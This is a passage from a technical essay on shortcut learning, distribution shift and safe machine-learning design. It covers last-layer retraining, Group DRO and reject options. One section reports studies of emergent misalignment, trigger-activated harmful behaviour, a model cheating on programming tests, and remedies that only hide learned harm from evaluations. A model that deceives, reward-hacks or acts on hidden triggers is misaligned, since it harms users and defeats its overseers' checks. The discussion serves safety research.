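Their evidence that hidden confounding explains the real results is weaker. The mix of shifts they found in real datasets fits a shifting confounder, but changes in the mechanism, such as differences in states' food stamp rules, can also cause concept shift. They also asked a language model to suggest possible confounders, but its suggestions are only hypotheses.

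Proxies improve accuracy, but they can add hazards. If people switch from cigarettes to vaping, stained fingers become a poor guide to nicotine use. In the solar loan project, the surname was an informative proxy, but using it was unfair. Reddy and colleagues themselves warn that a model which extracts as much information as possible within each domain may exploit sensitive or biased information. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a proxy stands for before deciding whether to keep it.

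### What a few outcomes from the new domain can add

The theorem is for designers who know nothing about outcomes in the new domain, but a hospital might be able to collect a few before relying on a model. Kostin and colleagues studied how much causal knowledge helps in that situation, using linear models. Their main example has two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. One symptom depends on the disease in the same way in every domain, while the causes and the other symptom shift by an amount $t$, measured in standard deviations of their noise. With plenty of training data, the squared errors in the new domain are:

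| Features used | Error | $t = 0$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | $2 + t^2$ | 2.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |

Using all four features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.2, after which it is better to drop the unstable symptom. Using only the causes is never best here, because a stable symptom adds information at no risk.

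The last row shows the risk of relying on incomplete causal knowledge. If only the first cause varies between the training domains, invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone. A model built on it has the largest error of the four at every value of $t$, even though its one feature is a cause of the outcome. Invariant risk minimisation also fails, because the model with all four features is stable across the training domains and the method therefore has no basis for dropping any of them.

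Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with many candidate models, each trained on a different set of features. It first discards candidates that differ too much from a model trained only on the new cases. It then combines the remaining candidates and repeatedly rejects those that are far from the combination. They prove that if a good and a bad candidate differ in error by $\Delta$, about $1/\Delta$ new cases are enough under their conditions, beyond a minimum number that depends on the number of features. With far fewer, no method can reliably benefit from the better candidate.

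Large shifts are therefore easier to handle than moderate ones, because bad models can be identified sooner. In the simulation, when the shift was moderate, the procedure did worse than the stable model with four new cases, but using eight reduced its error markedly. When the shift was large, the procedure found the stable model even if it started with every possible set of features and no causal knowledge.

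These results suggest a short trial with recorded outcomes as a safety check before a hospital relies on a model. A handful of cases may reveal a gross failure but miss a moderate one. The results concern average squared error in linear models, so they don't guarantee accuracy for a rare group that a small trial would probably miss.

### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

All the methods so far require the link from causes to outcome to stay fixed. Goddard and Xiang (2026) drop that requirement in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They rely instead on an effect of the outcome that is generated by a stable mechanism, together with features, but no outcomes, from the new domain.

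Suppose that among patients with a given exposure, those with an infection have an average temperature of 39°C and the others 37°C, in every hospital. The risk of infection at that exposure may differ, perhaps because a new strain is more contagious. If patients with this exposure at a new hospital have an average temperature of 37.5°C, the share with the infection is

$$\frac{37.5 - 37}{39 - 37} = 25\%$$

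The hospital has estimated the new risk without any confirmed diagnoses. In this case the anti-causal feature is the reliable one, so keeping only causal features would have removed the hospital's only means of adapting.

With more than two possible outcomes, the method generally needs one fewer of these effects than there are outcomes. The designer must also account for anything else that influences these effects. The program chooses features by searching for effects that look stable across the training domains and give a low estimated error in the new domain.

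In simulations with two outcomes and one stable effect, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. Goddard and Xiang made the change between domains severe by using coefficients that were always positive in training and never positive in the new domain. The method also did best at classifying a lamp's brightness into three levels, using data from a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with a known causal structure. These are good tests of whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but a hospital would have much more trouble confirming those assumptions.

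If doctors at the new hospital give fever medicine early, for instance, infected patients might average 38°C instead of 39°C. An average of 37.5°C would then mean that half the patients were infected, but the formula would still give 25%. Nobody could detect the mistake from the features alone, because fewer infections and milder fevers can lower the average temperature by the same amount.

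## Finding and removing unwanted rules in deep networks

A designer can exclude a feature from a table by deleting its column. This doesn't work for images, because an image has no column for "water in the background", only thousands of pixels that mean little individually. The network builds its own features from these pixels during training. Each layer turns its input numbers into new ones, called activations, and some activations in the later layers respond to things a person would recognise, such as feathers or waves.

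Designers can keep an unwanted feature out of the training data, stop the network from using it during training, or reduce its influence afterwards. All three approaches require first identifying the feature.

### Searching for a shortcut nobody suspects

Explaining a complex model after training might help someone find a hazard, though it doesn't make the model's design inherently safe. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building shortcuts into the training data, so that they knew what a good explanation should reveal. In one task, a network sorted hand X-rays by bone age, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs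 of dogs.

The test for whether a network had learned the tag was to add the tag to images that the network had placed in other age groups and count how many it then moved to the pre-puberty group. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and every group.

The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the most influential pixels, scores for how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and lists of the most influential training images. The heat maps highlighted the tag in tagged images. But someone who didn't suspect the tag might examine only ordinary images, and on those images the methods gave no conclusive sign of a flaw. Heat maps were unreliable for the blur even when the researchers knew about it. The maps also highlighted the tag in normal networks that didn't use it.

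Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had no warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the classifier. Among people who got a warning, only those who saw the concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

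Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, using simple artificial images, and then trained another program to predict a network's group from its explanations. On networks it had not seen, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential examples, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the program learned from dozens of networks already labelled as flawed or normal, which a hospital would not have if it had only one network and did not know what might be wrong with it.

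### Why heat maps highlight harmless features

A heat map can also be convincing for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues applied five popular heat-map methods to three groups of their networks. The first group had learned to use a watermark as a shortcut for recognizing dogs, the second was trained on balanced images in which the watermark didn't help, and the third had never seen the watermark.

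In all three groups, the methods gave the watermark area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, and about average importance when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

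Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better. But their results undermine the common use of heat maps as evidence that a network relies on a shortcut. A heat map that highlights a watermark would look much the same if the network had never seen a watermark in training. Clark and colleagues also warn that "correcting" the supposed shortcut could reduce accuracy for no benefit, because a network may use an uninformative watermark to work out what the image underneath looks like.

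### Removing the background before training

Removal is easier to study when the shortcut is known. The standard test is Waterbirds, the collection in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes how the dataset's creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 1,057 of waterbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land.

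Average accuracy says little about a group of 56, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network classifies least well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on four versions of the data and tested each on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on birds against plain grey:

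| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The last row is the nearest equivalent to deleting a column. If the designer removes the background in both training and use, the network cannot rely on it, and it classifies at least 95.5% of every group correctly. This is inherently safe design for this one hazard, even though the network is unreadable. But removing the background only from the training images leaves worst-group accuracy at 75.2%, because the network does not learn to ignore backgrounds. The designer would therefore need an accurate outline of every new bird. Outlines were available for the Waterbirds photographs, but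 a camera in a forest would not supply them.

Balancing the backgrounds in training gives 91.9% and requires no outlines when the network is used. This removes the reason to learn the shortcut, but the background is still in the images, so the network could still respond to it.

### Retraining the last layer

The table also suggests a repair. Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background classified birds against grey almost perfectly. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore changed only the weights, in four steps:

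1. Train a network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction, and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Collect a small set of new images with equal numbers from every group. The Waterbirds validation data allow 133 per group, or 532 in all.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

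Suppose one feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and another is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for a land background. Suppose also that the original last layer adds the bird feature to 1.5 times the background feature and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. A waterbird on land then scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and is misclassified. If retraining reduces the background's weight to 0.2, the score becomes $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and the prediction is correct. But retraining has only weakened the shortcut, so a half-hidden waterbird on land whose bird feature is $0.1$ is still misclassified, with a score of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$.

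Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | Sex | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
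| Toxic online comments | Mentions of a religion, race or other identity | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure how much accuracy is lost if nothing changes in deployment. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by about 4 points, while accuracy on the worst group rose by 18. The results were close to those of Group DRO, a worst-case training method that needs every training image labelled by group.

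The repair works only if the network has learned the useful feature. In the test by Shah and colleagues that paired digits with vehicles, a network trained without mismatched pairs didn't learn enough about the vehicles for a new last layer to recover them reliably. Mismatches in 1% of the training images were enough to fix this. The Waterbirds networks also had an advantage because they had been pretrained on ImageNet's photographs.

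Kirichenko and colleagues also compared repairing a network with training a new one. Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the repair and to 60.3% with full training. The repair can only reweight features that the network has already learned, so a designer who wants a large change in the rule has to intervene earlier and accept a greater loss of accuracy.

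### What the repair leaves behind

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds result and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them, but none of the cancers did. The researchers pasted patches onto some cancer images to create the missing group for testing:

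| Lesion | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

After the repair, the network missed far fewer cancers, but false alarms for harmless lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. The patch probably does not explain most of this change. Before the repair, the network detected cancers equally well with and without a patch, so the patch was not causing it to miss them. The original training set had more than seven harmless lesions for every cancer, while the retraining set had equal numbers. That difference alone would make the new last layer more likely to predict cancer.

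Le and colleagues also looked at what single features responded to. Retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on the skin images, including those on features that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of weights can separate the two responses within one feature. This evidence comes from heat maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. An object as salient as a bright patch could distort them.

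Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why the method sometimes seemed to work even without group labels. They varied the balance between groups separately in the original training set and the retraining set, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining produced a significant gain only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. Some methods improve the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the first network got wrong, which tend to come from the rare groups.

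The benefit therefore comes from the new data, not from anything special about the last layer. Someone has to supply the information that birds and backgrounds can vary separately. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) supplies it by guiding the network with the broader class that the labels share. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% on Waterbirds, even when every training bird appears against its matching background. This method avoids collecting counterexamples but still relies on a person's knowledge of what the task is about.

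None of these repairs meets Varshney and Alemzadeh's standard, because a doctor still couldn't read the repaired network or foresee its other errors. Each repair also targets only the hazard the designer had in mind. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to ignore backgrounds, it improved only slightly on drawings and other unusual renderings of the same objects, where backgrounds were not the main difference.

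### How narrow training can produce broad harm

The problem is harder in language models, because the unwanted rule may not concern anything visible in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

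The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such answers at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 40.7%. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice.

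The training data fit at least two rules equally well, "write insecure code" and "do harm". Testing the model on more coding requests can't show which one it has learned, because both predict insecure code. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that models learn the broad rule because it is easier for the training algorithm to find than the narrow one, which resembles simplicity bias in image networks.

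The effect also depends on context. In a control by Betley and colleagues, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The answers contained the same flawed code, but the model did not become broadly harmful.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

A language model's activations at each step form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. To ablate a direction is to set the activations' component along it to zero. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the result is

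$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, ablating $v = (1, 0)$ turns $h = (3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$.

Designers can remove an unwanted rule after a network has learned it. According to the survey of emergent abilities, researchers found a single direction in a small Qwen model that produced harmful behaviour. Adding it to the original model made up to half of its answers harmful, and ablating it from a fine-tuned model removed the harmful behaviour. The repair was less complete for the Llama model trained on financial advice, where pushing activations towards honesty reduced harmful answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The model's score on an honesty test still rose above the original model's, so a repair can look complete on one measure while more than half of the harmful answers remain.

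Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, intervene earlier:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations with statistical tools.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and pick out the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original data while ablating those directions.

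With the directions blocked, the model can't use them to reduce its training error, so it has to fit the data another way. In the insecure code task, blocking them cut harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The method required no changes to the data and no examples of the good behaviour wanted outside that task, an advantage over last-layer retraining, which needs counterexamples.

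Of the methods for language models, this one comes closest to dropping a feature before training, and it has the same weakness. When a designer deleted asthma from the pneumonia model, retraining could rebuild the effect from inhalers. A language model might likewise rebuild a blocked concept from directions that partly overlap with it. The second step also depends on a person recognising the dangerous concept, as the IBM team had to recognise the contract rule. The model learned the concept of harm in its original training, so fine-tuning with that concept blocked doesn't erase it.

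### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

The control with the security class suggests an easier remedy. If a request explains the bad behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea during fine-tuning by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction is left out when the model is in use.

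The simplest example is a dataset in which every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on it normally learns both traits. If each training prompt includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answers in English, in capital letters, once the instruction is removed.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait more probable before the model is trained on it. Training changes a model more when the model gave the correct answer a low probability $p$, because the usual loss is $-\log p$. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. Once the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the loss is only 0.05 and training has little effect.

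The same method reduced the broad harmful behaviour caused by training on insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported a similar effect when a model learned to cheat on programming tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider harmful behaviour, but it still learned to cheat.

That result also shows the method's limit. Inoculation changes the data before training, but the model still learns the unwanted behaviour and connects it to a context, so the right prompt can trigger it. In safety engineering terms, inoculation controls the hazard rather than excluding it, and this control fails if ordinary users write prompts that resemble the instruction.

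*Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that examined three remedies for harmful behaviour learned in training: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the data, and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The study found that all three could hide the behaviour from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data.

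### How anyone could check that a rule is gone

When the IBM team deleted a rule from its list, anyone could confirm this by reading the list. With a network, the most direct check is to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this when they added the hospital tag to other images, and a designer could do the same by swapping the backgrounds in Waterbirds. This test doesn't rely on an explanation, so it avoids the problems with heat maps. But it covers only the feature someone thought to change, on the kinds of images they tried.

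Tests of this kind are weakest at finding rules that apply only when a trigger is present. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request, and the model then gave broadly harmful answers only when the request contained that phrase. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A clean result would therefore provide almost no evidence about what the model does when the trigger appears.

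Checking the model's internal features could in principle reveal a rule that is not currently affecting the output. Researchers often do this with a dictionary, a large set of directions that together reconstruct the model's activations. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary built from familiar text can miss part of what the model does with unfamiliar text, such as text in another language, because the model then uses different directions. For example, if activity that lay along one direction in familiar text shifted by 30 degrees in unfamiliar text, the old direction would capture only 75% of its energy ($\cos^2 30° = 0.75$).

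Their method realigns the dictionary using new, unlabeled text, and they report that it does at least as well as retraining on that text. This helps a designer who already has examples from the new domain, but there may be none before deployment. If an inspection doesn't find a rule in familiar text, the rule may still show up in other text.

It may be easier to confirm that a model is using the right rule than to prove that it has no wrong ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for confirming the right rule on five language tasks. One task asked whether a price lay between two limits, and some of the new questions replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers first located the activations that represented the key steps of the calculation. For each new question, they copied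 those activations into the model's work on old questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer it had given to the new question, it was probably still doing the calculation properly.

This check predicted the correctness of answers to unfamiliar questions better than either the model's own confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. On average, it raised the AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It works only when researchers already know how the model solves the task, which they do only for fairly simple tasks. A correct calculation of a price range is also much easier to specify than harmless behaviour in general, so the method does not yet let researchers certify that a model fine-tuned on flawed data is safe.

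## Worst-case training, refusal to predict and limits on use

No check can prove that a model contains no unwanted rules, so designers can also assume that some remain and try to limit the damage. They can train the model to do tolerably well under the worst conditions they expect (a safety reserve), have it pass doubtful cases to a person (safe fail), or use it only under conditions that the training data cover.

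Limits on use are harder to classify. Keeping a model away from unfamiliar cases removes the mismatch between training and use, so it is inherently safe design with respect to that one hazard. But if it depends on people remembering where they may use the model, it is only a procedural safeguard.

### Safety factors and margins for a model

Varshney and Alemzadeh write $\theta$ for whatever the designer doesn't know about deployment, such as how common the outcome will be. Let $R(h, \theta)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ under those conditions, and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the loss of the best model for someone who knew $\theta$. They suggest choosing the model that minimises, or keeps within a limit, one of two quantities:

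$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h, \theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h, \theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The ratio corresponds to an engineer's safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. Both compare the model with the best achievable result because some conditions are hard for every model. If the best possible model errs on 30% of patients at some clinic, a model that errs on 31% there has little room to improve.

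Suppose that 95% of the training patients belong to one group and 5% to another. Model A errs on 2% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, while model B errs on 6% and 12%. Their overall errors depend on the mix of patients:

| Share of patients in the smaller group | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% (as in training) | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 12.5% | 6.75% | 6.75% |
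| 50% | 21% | 9% |
| 100% | 40% | 12% |

Empirical risk minimisation selects A. If A and B are the only models available and the mix could be anything, both of Varshney and Alemzadeh's objectives select B. A's error rate is at most 28 percentage points higher than B's, while B's is at most 4 points higher than A's. The ratios are much closer, with A's error rate at most 3.3 times B's and B's at most 3 times A's.

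The objectives can also lead to different choices. If the designer is sure that the smaller group will never exceed half of the patients, B is still better on the difference (4 points against 12), but A is better on the ratio (2.3 against 3). When each error is a missed diagnosis, the number of extra errors seems more important than the multiple, which is a reason to prefer the difference.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest capping the harm to a protected group at, for example, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. Model B is the more robust of the two, but it errs twice as often on the smaller group as on the larger one, so it would exceed this limit if every error did equal harm.

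### How Group DRO works

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions that the designer considers possible. In Group DRO, the set consists of every mixture of groups that the designer has named. If $R_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ is that group's share of the mixture, the problem is

$$\min_h \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(h)$$

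A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture always consists entirely of the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* does this in six steps:

1. Assign every training case to a group. A common choice is one group for each combination of the outcome and a suspected shortcut.
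2. Give all groups equal weight.
3. Pick a group at random, draw a case from it and compute the model's loss on that case.
4. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, in proportion to the group's new weight.
6. Go back to step 3.

For example, with $\eta = 0.5$ and losses of 0.1 and 1.0 in two groups, one update for each group changes their weights from 50% each to about 39% and 61%. Training time is within 5% of ordinary training time.

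Unlike Varshney and Alemzadeh's objectives, Group DRO doesn't subtract the best achievable loss. A group whose outcomes nobody can predict well will therefore keep a high weight, even though this does little to improve predictions for that group.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical reason for using the method. The paper groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered. The frequency of each combination of tests reflects medical practice when the data were collected, and practice may change.

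Group DRO, like extra weight on rare cases, stops helping once a large network fits every training case. When researchers trained networks in the usual way to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, Group DRO and ordinary training each reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test data. The researchers then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, so that a network could no longer fit every training case. Ordinary training lost accuracy on the rare group and scored 37.8%, while Group DRO scored 86.7%.

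Small groups need an extra safety margin, because their accuracy falls more between training and testing. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. The researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant they chose, so the margin is largest where the estimates are least reliable. Adding this margin raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

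A simpler alternative is to draw equally from every group throughout training. The researchers compared all three methods after tuning each one:

| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal draws | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training → Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
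| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

Sampling the groups equally achieved most of the benefit on the two image tasks. On the sentence task it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight. Group DRO avoids this by reducing a group's weight once the model does well on it.

### Why the groups have to be the right ones

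Group DRO protects only the groups that the designer has defined. If the designer of models A and B had grouped patients by sex, and the vulnerable 5% were spread evenly between men and women, model A would err on 3.9% of patients of each sex and model B on 6.3%. Group DRO would then select model A, even though it errs on 40% of the vulnerable patients.

Naming the right group is not always enough either. If the designers of the pneumonia model had made asthma patients a group, training would have fitted the recorded deaths among them more closely. Those deaths were few because the patients received intensive care, so the model would still have learned that asthma lowers the risk. Worst-case training over mixtures of groups protects against changes in how common each group is, but not against changes in outcomes within a group.

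The kinds of cases within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rarest group of the Waterbirds dataset. Accuracy on the worst group fell notably for most existing methods but held up for the paper's new method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them.

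Labelling the groups is often expensive. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation case, while last-layer retraining does not. Newer methods try to infer the groups, but some still need known groups later. *ProME* (2026), for instance, trains without group labels but uses them in the validation data to choose which model to keep.

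A designer could avoid using groups by training the model to guard against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. This tends to make models overly cautious, because the worst of these distributions may never occur. In experiments reported in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), DRO without groups sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with accuracy on the worst group close to zero. However, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that theoretical error bounds favour DRO over a rival method, robust satisficing, when the designer knows how large a shift will be but not its direction, though a hospital rarely knows either.

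*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) grouped lung scans by sex and diagnosis, which left only five training scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. Group DRO can also put nearly all the weight on one hard group when the dataset is small, so the study added a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality.

### Recent comparisons on tables

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applied worst-case training to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that predicts from a set of example records. In a simulation, 45% of the examples came from each of two large groups and 5% from each of two small ones. When TabPFN classified a new member of a small group, only 23% of its attention typically went to examples from that group. Retraining 0.016% of the model's weights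 with Group DRO raised this to 56%.

The method requires no group labels. It sorts the training records into clusters by their internal representation in TabPFN, separately for each outcome, and treats each cluster as a group. Kim and colleagues then tested accuracy on known groups, such as people of one sex with a high income. The table shows the average results on five standard datasets and on predicting income in three American states:

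| Model | Five datasets, average over groups | Five datasets, worst group | Income within a state, worst group | Income in another state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.88% | 46.03% | 66.05% | 64.33% |
| TabPFN | 73.75% | 47.94% | 66.80% | 64.17% |
| TabPFN with ordinary fine-tuning | 73.89% | 48.00% | 67.47% | 64.34% |
| GEORGE, an earlier method with estimated groups | 72.69% | 62.89% | 64.68% | 62.86% |
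| TabPFN with Group DRO | 79.31% | 72.57% | 71.06% | 68.32% |

The gain of nearly 25 points on the five datasets is large, but some of it may come simply from the model predicting the rarer outcome more often. Every test group combines a personal attribute with an outcome, and the average gives all groups equal weight, so predicting the rarer outcome more often will raise the score whether or not the model has become fairer.

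The income results are less encouraging. Of the five earlier robust methods in the main comparison, three did worse than boosted trees on the worst group within a state, and four did worse in a new state. The new method also failed in one state, Massachusetts, where it lowered accuracy on the worst group from 77.02% to 70.93%. The model trained there also did worse in Michigan (66.43% instead of 71.86%). Without labelled groups, a designer might not notice such a loss.

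*Contextures* (2025) cites a large earlier study in which reweighting the training data was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. That fits TableShift, where no robust method consistently beat boosted trees. Worst-case training has worked most clearly where researchers know the shortcut and can label every case for it, but a designer who knows that much could often remove the shortcut instead.

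### When a model declines to predict

A model with a reject option refers cases it can't predict reliably to a person, who then decides. In the simplest version, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of $c$, so the model should predict only when its chance of error is below $c$. If $c = 0.2$, the model refers every case for which its confidence is below 80%.

The rule depends on how accurate the confidence figures are, and it assumes that the person will do better than the model. The person also needs time to respond. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that nobody can step in when decisions are made in milliseconds, so the system can only stop in some reasonable way, as a train does when its driver lets go of the handle.

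Most classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, where the predicted outcome changes. Low confidence makes sense there if training cases are plentiful, because the two outcomes overlap around the boundary. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a blood marker $x$, its log-odds are $x - 5$, and the training patients had values from 0 to 10. At $x = 5.5$ its confidence is 62%, which reflects the many training patients with and without the illness near that value.

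At $x = 40$ the model's confidence is above 99.99%, though no training patient had a value above 10. The boundary there is an extension of the straight line the designer chose, so distance from it gives almost no information about the chance of error. A rule that refers uncertain cases to a person would refer the patient at 5.5, who is in a range the training data cover fairly well, and let the model decide the case of the patient at 40. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending every rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

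But with many features, almost every case is rare in some way. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so a hospital with 10,000 records will often see a combination that isn't in them. The designer has to decide which new combinations are different enough to matter, usually by measuring how far a case is from the training cases.

For images, a useful measure of distance has to come from the network's own features, which can miss what makes an image new. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes an experiment in which he and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard photograph collection, then showed it the other four. The network separated the six known classes from one another, and most of the unfamiliar images fell between them. But many landed among the known images, where no measure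 of distance based on those features could identify them as unfamiliar.

This happens because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If all the birds in the training photographs have two legs, nothing in training rewards a feature that counts legs. Dietterich reports major improvements from large pretrained models, which have learned to represent many more kinds of variation. He adds that no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty.

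### What conformal prediction guarantees

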